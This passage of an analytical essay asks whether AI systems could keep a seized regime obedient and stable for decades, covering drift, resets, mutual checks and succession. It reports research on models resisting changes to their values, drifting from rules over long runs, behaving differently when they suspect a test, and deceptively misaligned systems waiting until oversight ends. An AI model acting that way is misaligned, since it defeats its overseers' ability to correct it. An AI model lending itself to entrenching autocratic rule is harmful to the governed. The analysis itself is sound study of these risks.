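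A trait can also spread between models without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had one model generate data that seemed unrelated to its traits, such as lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model acquired the first one's traits, but only if both had started from the same underlying model. If a ruler's AI workforce built successive models from the same underlying model, they might therefore pass on a loyalty or a flaw that nobody could find in the training data. Switching to a different underlying model might stop this.

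Retraining a model for one purpose can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models then sometimes gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. A ruler who retrained his surveillance system every month to keep up with his opponents' habits could not assume that its loyalty would stay the same. Side effects can also be good, as OpenAI's training in remembering instructions seems to have improved its model's conduct more generally.

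Models may also resist retraining. Arike and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Such resistance would protect the values a ruler first chose from tampering, but it would also make it harder for him to correct a bad choice.

### What nobody has tested

The real deployments that researchers have described in detail are short. *Springdrift* (2026) reports on a single persistent agent that its developer deployed for 23 days, 19 of them in operation, and describes its evidence as limited. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, discusses two proposals for keeping an agent's objective stable: splitting a long goal into smaller ones, and training agents to reassess periodically whether they are still on course. No benchmark in the literature it covers tests whether either works over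 hours or days, let alone years.

Short tests will miss slow decay and rare lapses, so they probably make AI obedience look more durable than it is. But they may also exaggerate decay, because researchers apply pressure at almost every step, while a system guarding a residence might face a serious attempt to make it disobey only a few times a year.

The tests also become outdated quickly. Arike and colleagues advise against using theirs to compare later models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. A newer model's near-perfect score on a similar test may therefore overstate its steadiness. GPT-4o mini's failures, meanwhile, understate the obedience a ruler could expect from current systems.

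No experiment tests an AI's loyalty to a ruler. The pressure in these experiments came from emails, news stories and comments in code, not from a foreign intelligence service with years to study the system, so in this respect the results are too favourable to AI. The agents were also handling fictional money and imaginary patients, and Menon and colleagues saw some of them remark that they might be in a test. A model that suspects this may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

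Developers generally train these models to refuse serious harm. Such a model might refuse to shoot protesters on the first day, which would be disobedience but not evidence that obedience decays over time. A system built to obey a ruler would lack some of the values that drew GPT-5 mini away from its rule in the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, so commercial models may drift faster than his system would. However, he would probably have to build it by retraining a commercial model. If removing that model's objections to violence also changed its behaviour in ways he did not intend, his system would be less dependable than the evidence from commercial models suggests.

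## Whether resets and mutual checks can keep AI obedient for decades

In the experiments with long-running agents, some of the disobedience came from what a copy had added to its record, or lost from it, while working. A ruler could avoid much of this by replacing every copy each morning with a fresh one from the same stored version. Thirty years of rule might then require no more of any one copy than the coup did.

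Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the fullest case that an institution could stay true to a goal through resets and mutual checks. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They were not writing about coups, and they claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. But if they are right, holding power for decades may be no harder than seizing it.

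### Storing a loyalty without error

Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have wanted in situations they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store an AGI that had spent a long time learning from the ruler how he wants his instructions interpreted in hundreds of awkward cases. His officials could start it up and consult it decades later.

Computers can keep an AI intact by storing spare copies and correcting any that differ. In the discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Trammell, asked how much extra storage this would take, and Finnveden worked it out. He assumed that a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping each day. A bit stored only once then has a 0.4 per cent chance of staying correct for a billion years. If the computer instead stores each bit five times and resets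 all five to the majority value once a day, an error requires at least three of the five to flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) then has a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

A ruler needs far less. On the same assumptions, a one-terabyte model with every bit stored three times has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any error after 50 years. Trammell worried that so much duplication would burden a society that had to compete with others, but Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need it.

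This step of the argument is hard to fault for accidental errors. The arithmetic assumes that errors occur independently, and Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy goals an institution had stored in many places. For a ruler, deliberate action is the main danger, since insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count. A technician with access to every store could replace the loyal version with another, and error correction would then preserve the replacement just as reliably.

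### Why correct storage does not stop drift

An AI system that helps to govern cannot remain identical to its stored copy, because it has to learn who now runs a province, which smugglers have changed their routes and which of its own methods have stopped working. Error correction makes sure that a computer runs its programs correctly, but what the system learns may still change its goals.

Jim Buhler, another commenter, pointed out that if an AGI kept its goals apart from what it learned, they would stay fixed by default and nobody would need an elaborate institution to protect them. Finnveden largely agreed. He had mostly been imagining AGI that resembles people, whose values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so that new experience can shift them. Today's models look more like people in this respect. For example, training models to write insecure code also changed their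 answers to questions unrelated to programming.

A goal can also shift because the concepts in it shift. Suppose a system has orders to obey nobody from the interior ministry. If the ruler then splits the ministry in two and hands the police to a commissioner, the system has to decide what those orders mean.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that software will keep its values just because it never dies. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can also live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software "consistently rots". The comparison with firms is less convincing, because a firm cannot restore its founders exactly as they were at the start. The point about software is harder to answer, because programs often stop working when their surroundings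 change, even if their code does not, and an AI's stored loyalty would face the same problem.

### How an institution could keep drift in check

Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out drift in a single system, so they ask how an institution could keep pursuing its original goals even if some of its systems changed. They propose combining resets, tests, supervision and duplicated decisions.

Resets suit work that needs little background. A system that checks travel permits can return to its stored version every night without losing anything important. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because testers only need to know how the system behaves after a short history. They can put copies through simulated emergencies far more often than real ones happen. If every system needs to learn an important new fact, testers can teach it to a few copies and test those before telling the rest.

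Other work needs months of accumulated knowledge. A copy that has spent half a year designing a radar can't be reset each day, so a copy that has changed much less would have to approve each new design. This supervisor might not understand every detail, but it would only need to stop anything catastrophic.

For a high-stakes decision, the institution would start many copies of the original system and brief each one differently, for example by presenting the evidence in another order. If something in one copy's briefing leads it astray, the others outvote it. A vote can't easily choose among thousands of possible plans, so a few systems would propose plans and a majority would have to approve one as safe. The paper compares this to the rule in some armed forces that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

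MacAskill restated the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using a constitution as his example. A government would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give the AGI power over the army and police. It would then store copies in many places and reload the original to check that the working systems had not drifted from it. He likens this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. A usurper could store a system trained on his wishes instead of the founders'.

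The institution could also keep its systems away from any argument or fact that regularly unsettled them. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

They are less sure of this than of the claim about storage, which they call solid. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident in the stability of a civilisation that accepts complete stagnation.

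### When a reset helps

How much a reset helps depends on why the system fails. Suppose a copy's chance of a fatal lapse is 0.001 per cent on its first day and rises by 0.001 percentage points each day after that. A single copy left running would have about an even chance of failing within a year. If the ruler replaced it with a fresh copy every week, he would have a 75 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without a fatal lapse. If he replaced it every day, the chance would be 93 per cent.

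Resets would achieve nothing if a fresh copy were as likely to lapse on any given day as an old one. They also do little against a foreign intelligence service that has found a way to give any copy false orders.

The experiments suggest that some disobedience grows the longer a copy runs. GPT-5 mini followed an unwelcome rule in its first programming job but had broken it by the ninth, so a ruler might have kept it obedient by starting each job with a fresh copy. Resets would not help with a model that refused to shoot protesters on its first day, because each fresh copy would refuse too.

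A usurper could also save the version of the AI that carried out the coup and restore it years later, for instance when a crowd gathers outside the palace. Most AI systems have passed only drills, but this one would have obeyed while judges and generals were telling it not to. Restoring it would partly address the worry that a ruler's later systems have never had to obey a contested order.

Resetting the AI to the version that obeyed a ruler during his coup would not remove every doubt about its obedience. That version may have arrested ministers without ever having to fire on a crowd, and by the time he restored it, his enemies would have had years to study the model. A deceptively misaligned system might also have obeyed because the coup suited its own purposes.

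### A restored copy in a changed country

An AI reset to a copy saved in the first year of a reign knows nothing of what has happened since. In the second year, a page of notes might be enough to bring it up to date. By the thirtieth, it would never have heard of most of the generals, and the constitution, the currency and the neighbouring governments might all have changed.

Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that computers could preserve goals without error but proposes restarts to end a lock-in. A system that returned to an earlier configuration would no longer suit current conditions, and others might then keep it from regaining control. A reset could bring down a regime if the whole controlling system restarted, as Formation Research imagines, but could protect it if experienced systems kept working alongside the restored ones, as Finnveden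 and colleagues propose. A ruler who followed the latter plan would have to stagger his resets and make sure nobody else could order all of them at once.

Somebody also has to brief the restored copy. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is usually easy to summarise a good decision so that it sounds terrible. Suppose the ruler restores the oldest version of his AI to judge whether the palace security system is still loyal. If the briefing says that the system helped to arrest the defence minister in the twelfth year but leaves out the minister's plot, the old version may conclude that the system has turned against the government.

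Giving many copies of an AI different briefings would expose a slant that came from the order or wording of the facts. This would help much less if one faction controlled the archives behind all the briefings. Over a long reign, whoever keeps the regime's records could therefore become as dangerous to the ruler as the head of his guard.

### Defects that every copy shares

If the stored version was deceptively misaligned from the start, perfect storage preserves the deception and each reset restores it. Voting among copies doesn't help, because they all have the same hidden goal, and a supervisor built from the same version may approve actions it should stop.

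Finnveden and colleagues rely on testing and on tools that let people read what happens inside a model. They concede that a system might recognise situations that testers cannot fake, such as a very long history, and behave badly only in those, so they would have other systems supervise it in such situations. They also expect that an institution willing to pay for it could probably, in time, develop AGI whose workings people could understand in detail. Until then, a ruler who had captured someone else's AI in a hurry would not understand the system he had stored.

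AI systems can share a defect without having a hidden goal. Wei Dai, another commenter on the forum, described a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, so they all accept it and start to pursue something else. Nobody has tampered with the stored goal, and a vote among the systems would approve the change.

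Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought that a civilisation that wanted to keep reasoning about its values could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. One that only wanted stability could be "unreasonably conservative", with most systems doing narrow jobs and none doing anything like philosophy, though he thought this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted that a society could fully separate philosophy from technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that the expected harm from lock-in mattered more than whether it was feasible.

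Even if a dictator has little use for philosophy, his AI systems have to reason about authority. An opponent might argue that the dictator's latest order is void because he gave it under duress, or that a loyal system would protect him from his own worst decisions. If such an argument convinces one copy of the model, it will probably convince the others. The dictator could forbid his systems to consider these arguments, but then they would also obey an order that someone really had forced him to give.

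### Who decides what counts as drift

An institution can't correct drift unless somebody can recognise it. Circumstances change, so a system that behaves differently in the tenth year may have drifted or may just be applying the same goal to new facts.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that an AI system has drifted. The changed system may plainly contradict what the original said it wanted. A less informed version, given a fair summary of the changed system's reasoning, may be sure that the changed system has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken. Or the system's conclusions may depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it was given the arguments.

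They also compare two ways to organise the checking: every system could hold the institution's goals itself, or the others could try to do what one central interpreter wants. They lean towards the central interpreter when the goals are complex, because a system that is unsure can ask it, and systems with separate copies of the goals might come to disagree and fight. This creates a single point of failure, and they would reduce that risk by having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acted.

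A personal dictatorship is simpler in one respect, because the AI systems can ask the ruler what he wants instead of working out what a constitution means. This makes the goal easy to state, but resets create a different problem. In the first year the ruler may have told his systems to trust his brother and watch the navy, and by the tenth he may have jailed his brother and come to depend on the admirals. If the stored version had learned his early list of friends and enemies, every reset would restore loyalties he had given up. The stored version should contain only the rule that his current orders prevail and some way to tell that the orders are his.

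Even if resets and mutual checks prevent drift, the ruler's control still depends on how the AI systems recognise him. A rival who took over the channel he uses to give orders could command the systems without changing their goals, so tests for drift would find nothing wrong. An official who decides when to restore an old version would have similar power. If the palace guard refused to join his plot, he could declare that it had drifted and replace it with an earlier version. The ruler could keep that decision for himself while he is alive and fit to make it, but he would have to understand the evidence or trust an AI system to explain it.

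### An easier problem, if there are no rivals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a system much cleverer than its makers. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, so its own AI would not have to keep up with less obedient systems, and it could use slow and expensive methods to check its AI. The AI's values would only have to be similar enough to its makers'. For example, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases as long as it stopped all the flagrant ones.

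The point about similar values applies to much of a ruler's work. An AI tax system that differs from him on a few exemptions, for example, does him no harm. There is less room for error about whom to obey, because an AI that differs from him only on whether his chief of staff may give orders in his name could lead to his losing office.

Michael Plant, another commenter on the forum, noticed that the paper seemed to conflict with the pessimism of people who think nobody will manage to align advanced AI. Finnveden replied that the pessimists mostly agree that the problem has a solution, but doubt that people will find it in time, on what may be their only attempt. The paper says that alignment is probably solvable given enough time and investment, but leaves open whether anyone will solve it before AGI is in wide use.

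A new ruler is badly placed to benefit from this answer, because he must immediately use whatever AI he had when he took power. According to the paper, highly stable institutions also might not be feasible as soon as AGI exists, because the stabilising technology could take longer to develop. If he goes ahead with AI that nobody knows how to align, misaligned AI may end up in charge, according to the paper, and he would then lose power too.

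The assumption of dominance is even harder to meet. The authors' argument about outside threats applies to an institution with uncontested military and economic superiority, such as a world government might have. It could assign a loyal AGI to watch every person, which they think would cost a small share of its output. But few usurpers would control more than one country, and their neighbours would keep building better AI.

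Forethought accepts that a single country could lock in its own regime, but expects this to last indefinitely only if the country later dominates the world or can keep a stable share of global power. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues that technology could remove most of the things that have ended regimes, including death, disorder and natural disasters, but that competition between societies is the most likely to remain. Competition might fade if the first country to develop advanced AI pulled far ahead, if the great powers agreed to divide up territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

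A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, raised a related objection. If several institutions lock in conflicting goals and fight, natural selection may determine what survives, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

Competition with a rival state also rules out the easiest protections against drift. The ruler can't freeze technology, forbid his systems to study new ideas or refuse every update. If the rival puts all of its AI to work on weapons, he may not even be able to assign several supervisors to each working system. The measures that would keep his AI obedient could therefore weaken his state, and he would have to decide each year how much weakness to accept.

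### Building stability a little at a time

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could make these investments in stages. It could first invest enough to expect a few decades in power, then use those decades to make its rule last a few centuries. Along the way, it could learn how to design more stable AI, and it would not have to decide immediately what it wanted to preserve.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for using one period of power to secure a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. They could start by just keeping their posts and lock in particular laws later.

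How long such a regime lasts depends on its chance of surviving each period. If that chance is 90 per cent and each period is twice as long as the one before, the yearly risk halves with each period, and about half of such regimes would last a thousand years. Each would eventually fall, though, because the risk per period stays at 10 per cent. To have a good chance of lasting for ever, a regime would also have to reduce the risk per period. If that risk started at 10 per cent and halved each time, about 81 per cent of regimes would never fall.

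Real dictators have not usually managed this. Sudduth and Bell found that leaders who overthrow a regime have some protection from outside challengers, but even that wears off within a decade. MacAskill's leaders might do better because AI systems could replace the supporters who drift away. But one commenter, Jacob Watts, noted that the example seems to assume that the leaders' motives stay constant and that power lets them gather more power. Leaders who feel safe may spend their money on monuments instead of better tests of the AI, or quarrel over who should control its stored versions.

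Advanced AI could also make the first ten years harder. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to speed up research and politics so much that people might live through a great deal of upheaval in a single year. They think rulers who only wanted to stay alive and in power might have to make their societies much more stable than they would otherwise be. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, the first decade, which MacAskill's leaders take for granted, could contain as many crises as a century does now.

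### The fifth year and the fiftieth

Resetting AI to stored versions can help a ruler a good deal in his fifth year in power. The versions are still recent, so they need little briefing, and one of them may have obeyed him during the coup. He could staff permit offices, patrols and night guard posts with copies that nobody trusts for more than a day. But ruling requires more than this, so AI that is good enough for a coup may not be good enough for government.

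A ruler who has just seized power lacks a reason to believe that the stored version of his AI is sound, because he has had little time to test it. If he took the system over from a company or an army, its makers know it better than he does. The people who can restore or rewrite it are probably still human, since he will not have had time to replace them. His rivals are at their most active, so running his AI slowly would be dangerous. The argument for long-lasting obedience is weakest in this early period, because nearly everything it depends on takes years to build.

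By the fiftieth year much of that may be in place. Most regimes whose AI had a serious hidden defect would have fallen, so the survivors would tend to have better systems. The checks would have a long track record, and AI systems could look after the stored versions themselves. If the regime had also outlasted or absorbed its foreign rivals, the ruler's greatest problem might be his own age, and the case made by Finnveden and colleagues would apply almost in full.

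A regime that still had rivals could not have kept the model it started with, because fifty-year-old AI would be no match for its rivals' newer systems. It would have replaced its trusted version perhaps dozens of times. Old versions could help to test new ones, but a weak system can't easily judge a much stronger one. One proposal is to make each new system only slightly more capable than any one of its testers, in the hope that several testers together could check its decisions. A ruler could do that if his rivals gave him time, but he would be most tempted to skip a step when they were catching up.

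## Whom the AI obeys when the ruler dies

An AI system whose only rule is to follow a ruler's current orders has nobody to obey when he dies. A plotter doesn't face this problem during a coup, because he expects to survive the coup. A ruler who holds power until his death does face it, and he won't be there to correct whatever goes wrong.

Perfect obedience to one man makes succession harder. An officer who served the old ruler still has a rank, a salary and colleagues after the ruler dies, so he has reasons to serve the successor. An AI system loyal only to the old ruler has no such reasons, so its makers have to decide in advance whom it should obey next. That requires choosing a successor, which dictators have usually avoided.

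### The danger of naming an heir

According to *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), most authoritarian rulers refuse to name a successor because an heir could gather supporters and take over early. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. Having no heir is also dangerous, because an old ruler's supporters cannot count on his successor to reward them. They start preparing for the struggle that will follow his death, and some may decide to strike first.

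The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler is safer when his eldest son inherits, because the elite knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Domestic enemies deposed 16 per cent of monarchs where the eldest son inherited, 49 per cent where kings were elected, and 57 per cent where the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before his sons. Dividing by the average length of reigns gives yearly risks of about 0.7, 4 and 6 per cent.

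When brothers inherited, there was always a known heir, but he was on average less than ten years younger than the king, compared with 22 years when the eldest son inherited. An heir too old to wait for the king to die may therefore be worse than no heir, though the difference between inheritance by brothers and election disappears in some of the statistical models.

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to impose inheritance by the eldest son, which would exaggerate its benefits. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared different periods within the same state, and still found that this rule cut the risk of deposition by about two-thirds. But states that used it were at first more likely to lose their kings to foreign enemies, perhaps because the heirs were often inexperienced.

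A king's family also protected him. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, found that monarchs with more relatives were less likely to lose their thrones to the elite. A ruler guarded by AI would need this protection less, but an heir would still have a motive to remove him.

Recent dictators have had trouble with heirs too. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe because he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. The heir is often in danger as well. Prospect describes being Mao Zedong's nominated successor as one of the most dangerous jobs in China. Of the men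 who held it, Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash.

### What happens when a dictator dies in office

Despite these dangers, dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the same regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left office in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

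Part of the gap comes from selection, since a ruler who dies in office has already avoided being overthrown. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also think that the elite around a dying ruler has usually supported him for years and stands to lose its privileges in a fight, so it quickly agrees on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution, but it went to the prime minister and the regime survived.

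This explanation implies that a regime is less likely to survive its ruler's death if he has replaced his allies with AI, because the smooth successions depended on a group of people who had something to lose and could settle on a candidate. Among highly personalised dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, 22 per cent collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of dictatorships with stronger institutions. A regime staffed mostly by AI that obeys one man would be more personalised than any of these.

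A ruler's death was more dangerous in medieval Europe than in modern dictatorships. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) quotes a study of 28 states over 800 years, which found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war and that fixed hereditary succession reduced it.

### When the regime survives but its policies do not

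The economist Bryan Caplan sees succession as the main weakness of totalitarian rule. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. After their deaths, Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. When Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, his moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union disintegrated.

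This doesn't contradict the 87 per cent, because both regimes survived, with their Communist parties still in power after Stalin and Mao. Caplan is asking whether the next leader will carry on the founder's policies. In long-lived regimes more generally, *After Putin* reports that repression tends to ease in the five years after the leader goes.

Caplan blames the change mainly on the existence of richer and freer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries, and they lost faith in their own system. AI officials might not lose faith, but a human heir still could, and his change of mind would matter more if the AI obeyed him. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and stopped public discussion of the Party's past mistakes. An heir whose army and ministries were all AI systems that obeyed him would have no colleagues able to do that.

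### Four principals an AI could obey

A ruler could have his AI systems built to obey any of four principals. The first is the ruler himself, as a named person. The second is whoever holds an office, such as the presidency. The third is an heir he names, whom the systems would obey once he was dead or unfit to rule. The fourth is a charter, a set of rules for who may give which orders and who comes next. The table shows what an AI that faithfully obeyed each principal would do in five hard cases.

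| Principal | Sudden death | Dementia | Forged or coerced order | Two rival claimants | Heir who wants the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Has nobody to give it new orders | Follows his confused orders | Obeys if the order seems to be his | Obeys neither | Ignores the heir |
| Holder of an office | Obeys the next holder | Obeys him until someone removes him | Obeys if the order seems to be the holder's | Must decide who holds the office | Obeys the heir once he has the office |
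| Named heir | Obeys the heir | Obeys the ruler until someone finds him unfit | May accept a false change of heir | Must decide which naming counts | Obeys the heir |
| Written charter | Follows the charter's line of succession | Applies the charter's test of fitness | Refuses what the charter forbids | Must interpret the charter | Holds the heir to the charter |

An AI loyal to a named person protects him well while he lives, because killing him would not give an assassin an army. If he dies suddenly, the AI might stop working or keep enforcing his last orders. If he had closed the border that week, it could stay closed until someone retrained the AI, and whoever did so first would have a strong claim to be the next ruler. The ruler's allies can foresee this, so they have a reason to gain control of the engineers before he dies.

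Courtiers might also hide the ruler's death. North Korea announced Kim Il-sung's death after 34 hours and Kim Jong-il's after more than two days (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). During such a delay, courtiers who could imitate the ruler's voice might command an AI that still treated him as alive. The AI systems guarding his bedroom would probably detect his death first, so he would need to decide beforehand whom they should tell.

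Dementia in a sitting ruler is becoming more likely as dictators get older. According to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. Dementia also has no clear starting date. A ruler might order a minister's arrest on Monday and ask on Tuesday why the man has not come to dinner. An AI built to do what the ruler intends must then decide which day to go by. If it always follows the latest order, his enemies can steer it by being the last people to speak to him. If it prefers what he wanted in earlier years, it has started to overrule him.

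A charter could require a medical test, but then whoever appoints the doctors can remove the ruler. If the AI carries out the test itself, it decides when he stops being its principal.

The most valuable order to forge is one that changes the succession, because the ruler who supposedly gave it will soon be dead and unable to deny it. A charter can guard against forgery and coercion by delaying any change of heir. If a change takes effect only after the ruler has confirmed it in private three times over 90 days, a kidnapper would have to hold him for three months without anybody noticing. But a ruler who learned that he had a week to live could not change his heir, even if he had just discovered that the heir was plotting against him.

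An AI built to obey whoever holds an office may not obey the person who actually rules. Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, while Vladimir Putin held most of the power. An AI army built to obey the president would have obeyed Medvedev. In Kazakhstan, it would have obeyed Tokayev from 2019, nearly three years before he moved against Nazarbayev. Naming a person instead of an office doesn't always settle the matter either. Kokkonen and Sundell give the Norman invasion of England in 1066 as an example of what happened when kings changed their minds about their heirs and left doubt about who was legitimate. An AI could remove some of this doubt by keeping a dated record of every nomination, unless someone tampered with the record.

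An obedient AI would help an heir undo the founder's work as faithfully as it had helped the founder. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, traditional religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. A charter enforced by AI might have kept the monuments standing, but it would also have prevented Akhenaten's successors from correcting his mistakes, including any that endangered the dynasty.

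### Can the heir take over early?

A named heir would gain much more from an AI army than a medieval prince gained from his title. A prince who killed his father still had to persuade the nobles to accept him. If AI systems will obey the heir as soon as the ruler is dead or unfit, the heir only has to make one of those things happen, or make it appear to the systems that one has. This gives him a constant reason to act early, which grows stronger as he and the ruler age.

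The ruler could order the systems never to obey an heir who had harmed him. But they would then have to investigate his death while the country waited for a leader, and a rival could disqualify the heir by framing him. The ruler could also keep the heir's name secret, even from the heir, by storing it where the systems would read it only after his death. Nobody would then know that they stood to gain from killing him. But the elite would have no known successor to agree on, and when the name came out, people would have to believe that nobody had changed it. For example, few generals would believe a security chief who announced that the name was his own.

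A binding agreement might work better, since AI could be the independent enforcer that Svolik says dictatorships lack. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. A ruler and his heir might do the same. The systems would obey the ruler while he lived and then the heir, and neither man could change this alone.

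If the ruler's own army would refuse an order to disinherit the heir, the heir would no longer have to fear being purged as Liu Shaoqi was, which removes one reason to strike first. He could still be impatient, so Tullock's advice to choose somebody much younger would remain useful. The ruler would also have to give up part of his power, which a man who seized a state so that nobody could refuse him might not accept.

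### Whether the AI that chooses the ruler is the ruler

In three rows of the table, the AI has to settle a dispute between claimants. How much power this gives it depends on how much judgement the succession rule requires. Choosing "the person best able to continue the ruler's work" requires far more than identifying "the eldest living son". Kokkonen and Sundell open their paper with Rousseau's remark that people had preferred the risk of children, monsters or imbeciles as rulers to disputes over the choice of good kings. A ruler who feared his own AI might likewise risk a worse successor to have a rule that left the AI nothing to decide.

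Even a clear rule can cause trouble if circumstances change. Had AI systems enforced Uzbekistan's constitution in 2016, they would have backed the chairman of the Senate against a prime minister whom the elite had already accepted, which could have turned an orderly succession violent. If the systems had deferred to the elite instead, the constitution would not have been their principal.

Judges also settle disputes over who should govern, and they aren't usually called rulers, but they depend on other people to carry out their decisions. An AI that controlled the army could enforce its own decisions, and there might be nobody who could overrule it. All its copies would probably reach the same decision, which would make fighting within the army less likely but would also mean that one convincing forgery could decide the succession.

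The AI's position after it chooses between claimants matters more than the choice itself. If it then simply obeys the new ruler, its power over him ends. But if it can keep judging whether he satisfies the charter, and stop obeying when it thinks he doesn't, he governs only with its permission. A charter that binds an heir to the founder's policies needs an enforcer with that power, so a ruler who wants his policies to outlive him has to leave someone or something above his successor.

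### A ruler who does not age

Longer life might postpone the problem of succession. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. According to the page for an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he puts the chance at 80 per cent for Stalin. The episode's guest, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. Finnveden and colleagues, writing in 2022, cite a then-unpublished analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

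The two estimates concern different people. Most dictators lose power before they are old, so ending ageing would not extend their rule. Stalin and Mao had already defeated their rivals. *After Putin* covers personalist leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years. Of these, 40 per cent died in office, as did 50 per cent of those aged 65 or over. A usurper whose AI had protected him for 20 years would be more like these leaders than like the average dictator.

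An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If two dictators in a hundred ruled for 200 years longer and the other 98 gained nothing, the average gain would be four years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against immortality* raised this objection and doubted that the historical data were rich enough to detect a few rulers who might stay in power for a thousand years. Sandberg's figure is therefore good evidence that ageing doesn't usually end a dictatorship, but weak evidence about the most durable ones.

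Life extension would also undermine Tullock's solution. A son can wait patiently for a father who will probably die in 20 years, but he has no reason to wait for one who won't die of old age. An ageless ruler could still die in an accident or be assassinated, so he would need a succession plan, and any heir he named would have more reason than a medieval prince to kill him.

### An AI as regent

A ruler could leave power to the AI itself. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that, since AI systems don't die, a regime could use them to keep itself unchanged for millennia. The AI would then obey a charter or a record of the ruler's wishes instead of a living person, and there would be no further successions.

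In European monarchies, regents usually governed for a child until he was old enough to rule, and an AI could do this too. If the charter transferred power on the heir's eighteenth birthday, the AI would have little to decide. But if the charter transferred power when the heir was ready, the AI could keep ruling for as long as it judged that he wasn't.

Obedience would not be enough for an AI to serve as a permanent regent. A living ruler can correct the AI when it misunderstands him, but after his death nobody has the authority to do that, and a small misreading of his wishes could guide policy for decades. A deceptively misaligned AI would also have a good reason to behave perfectly until he dies, since his death would remove the one person entitled to object.

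The ruler could try to test the regent by pretending to be dead for a month and watching what it did, but the systems that guard him would know he was alive. He could instead tell an isolated copy of the regent that he had died, though it might suspect a test, as some agents did in Menon and colleagues' investment experiments.

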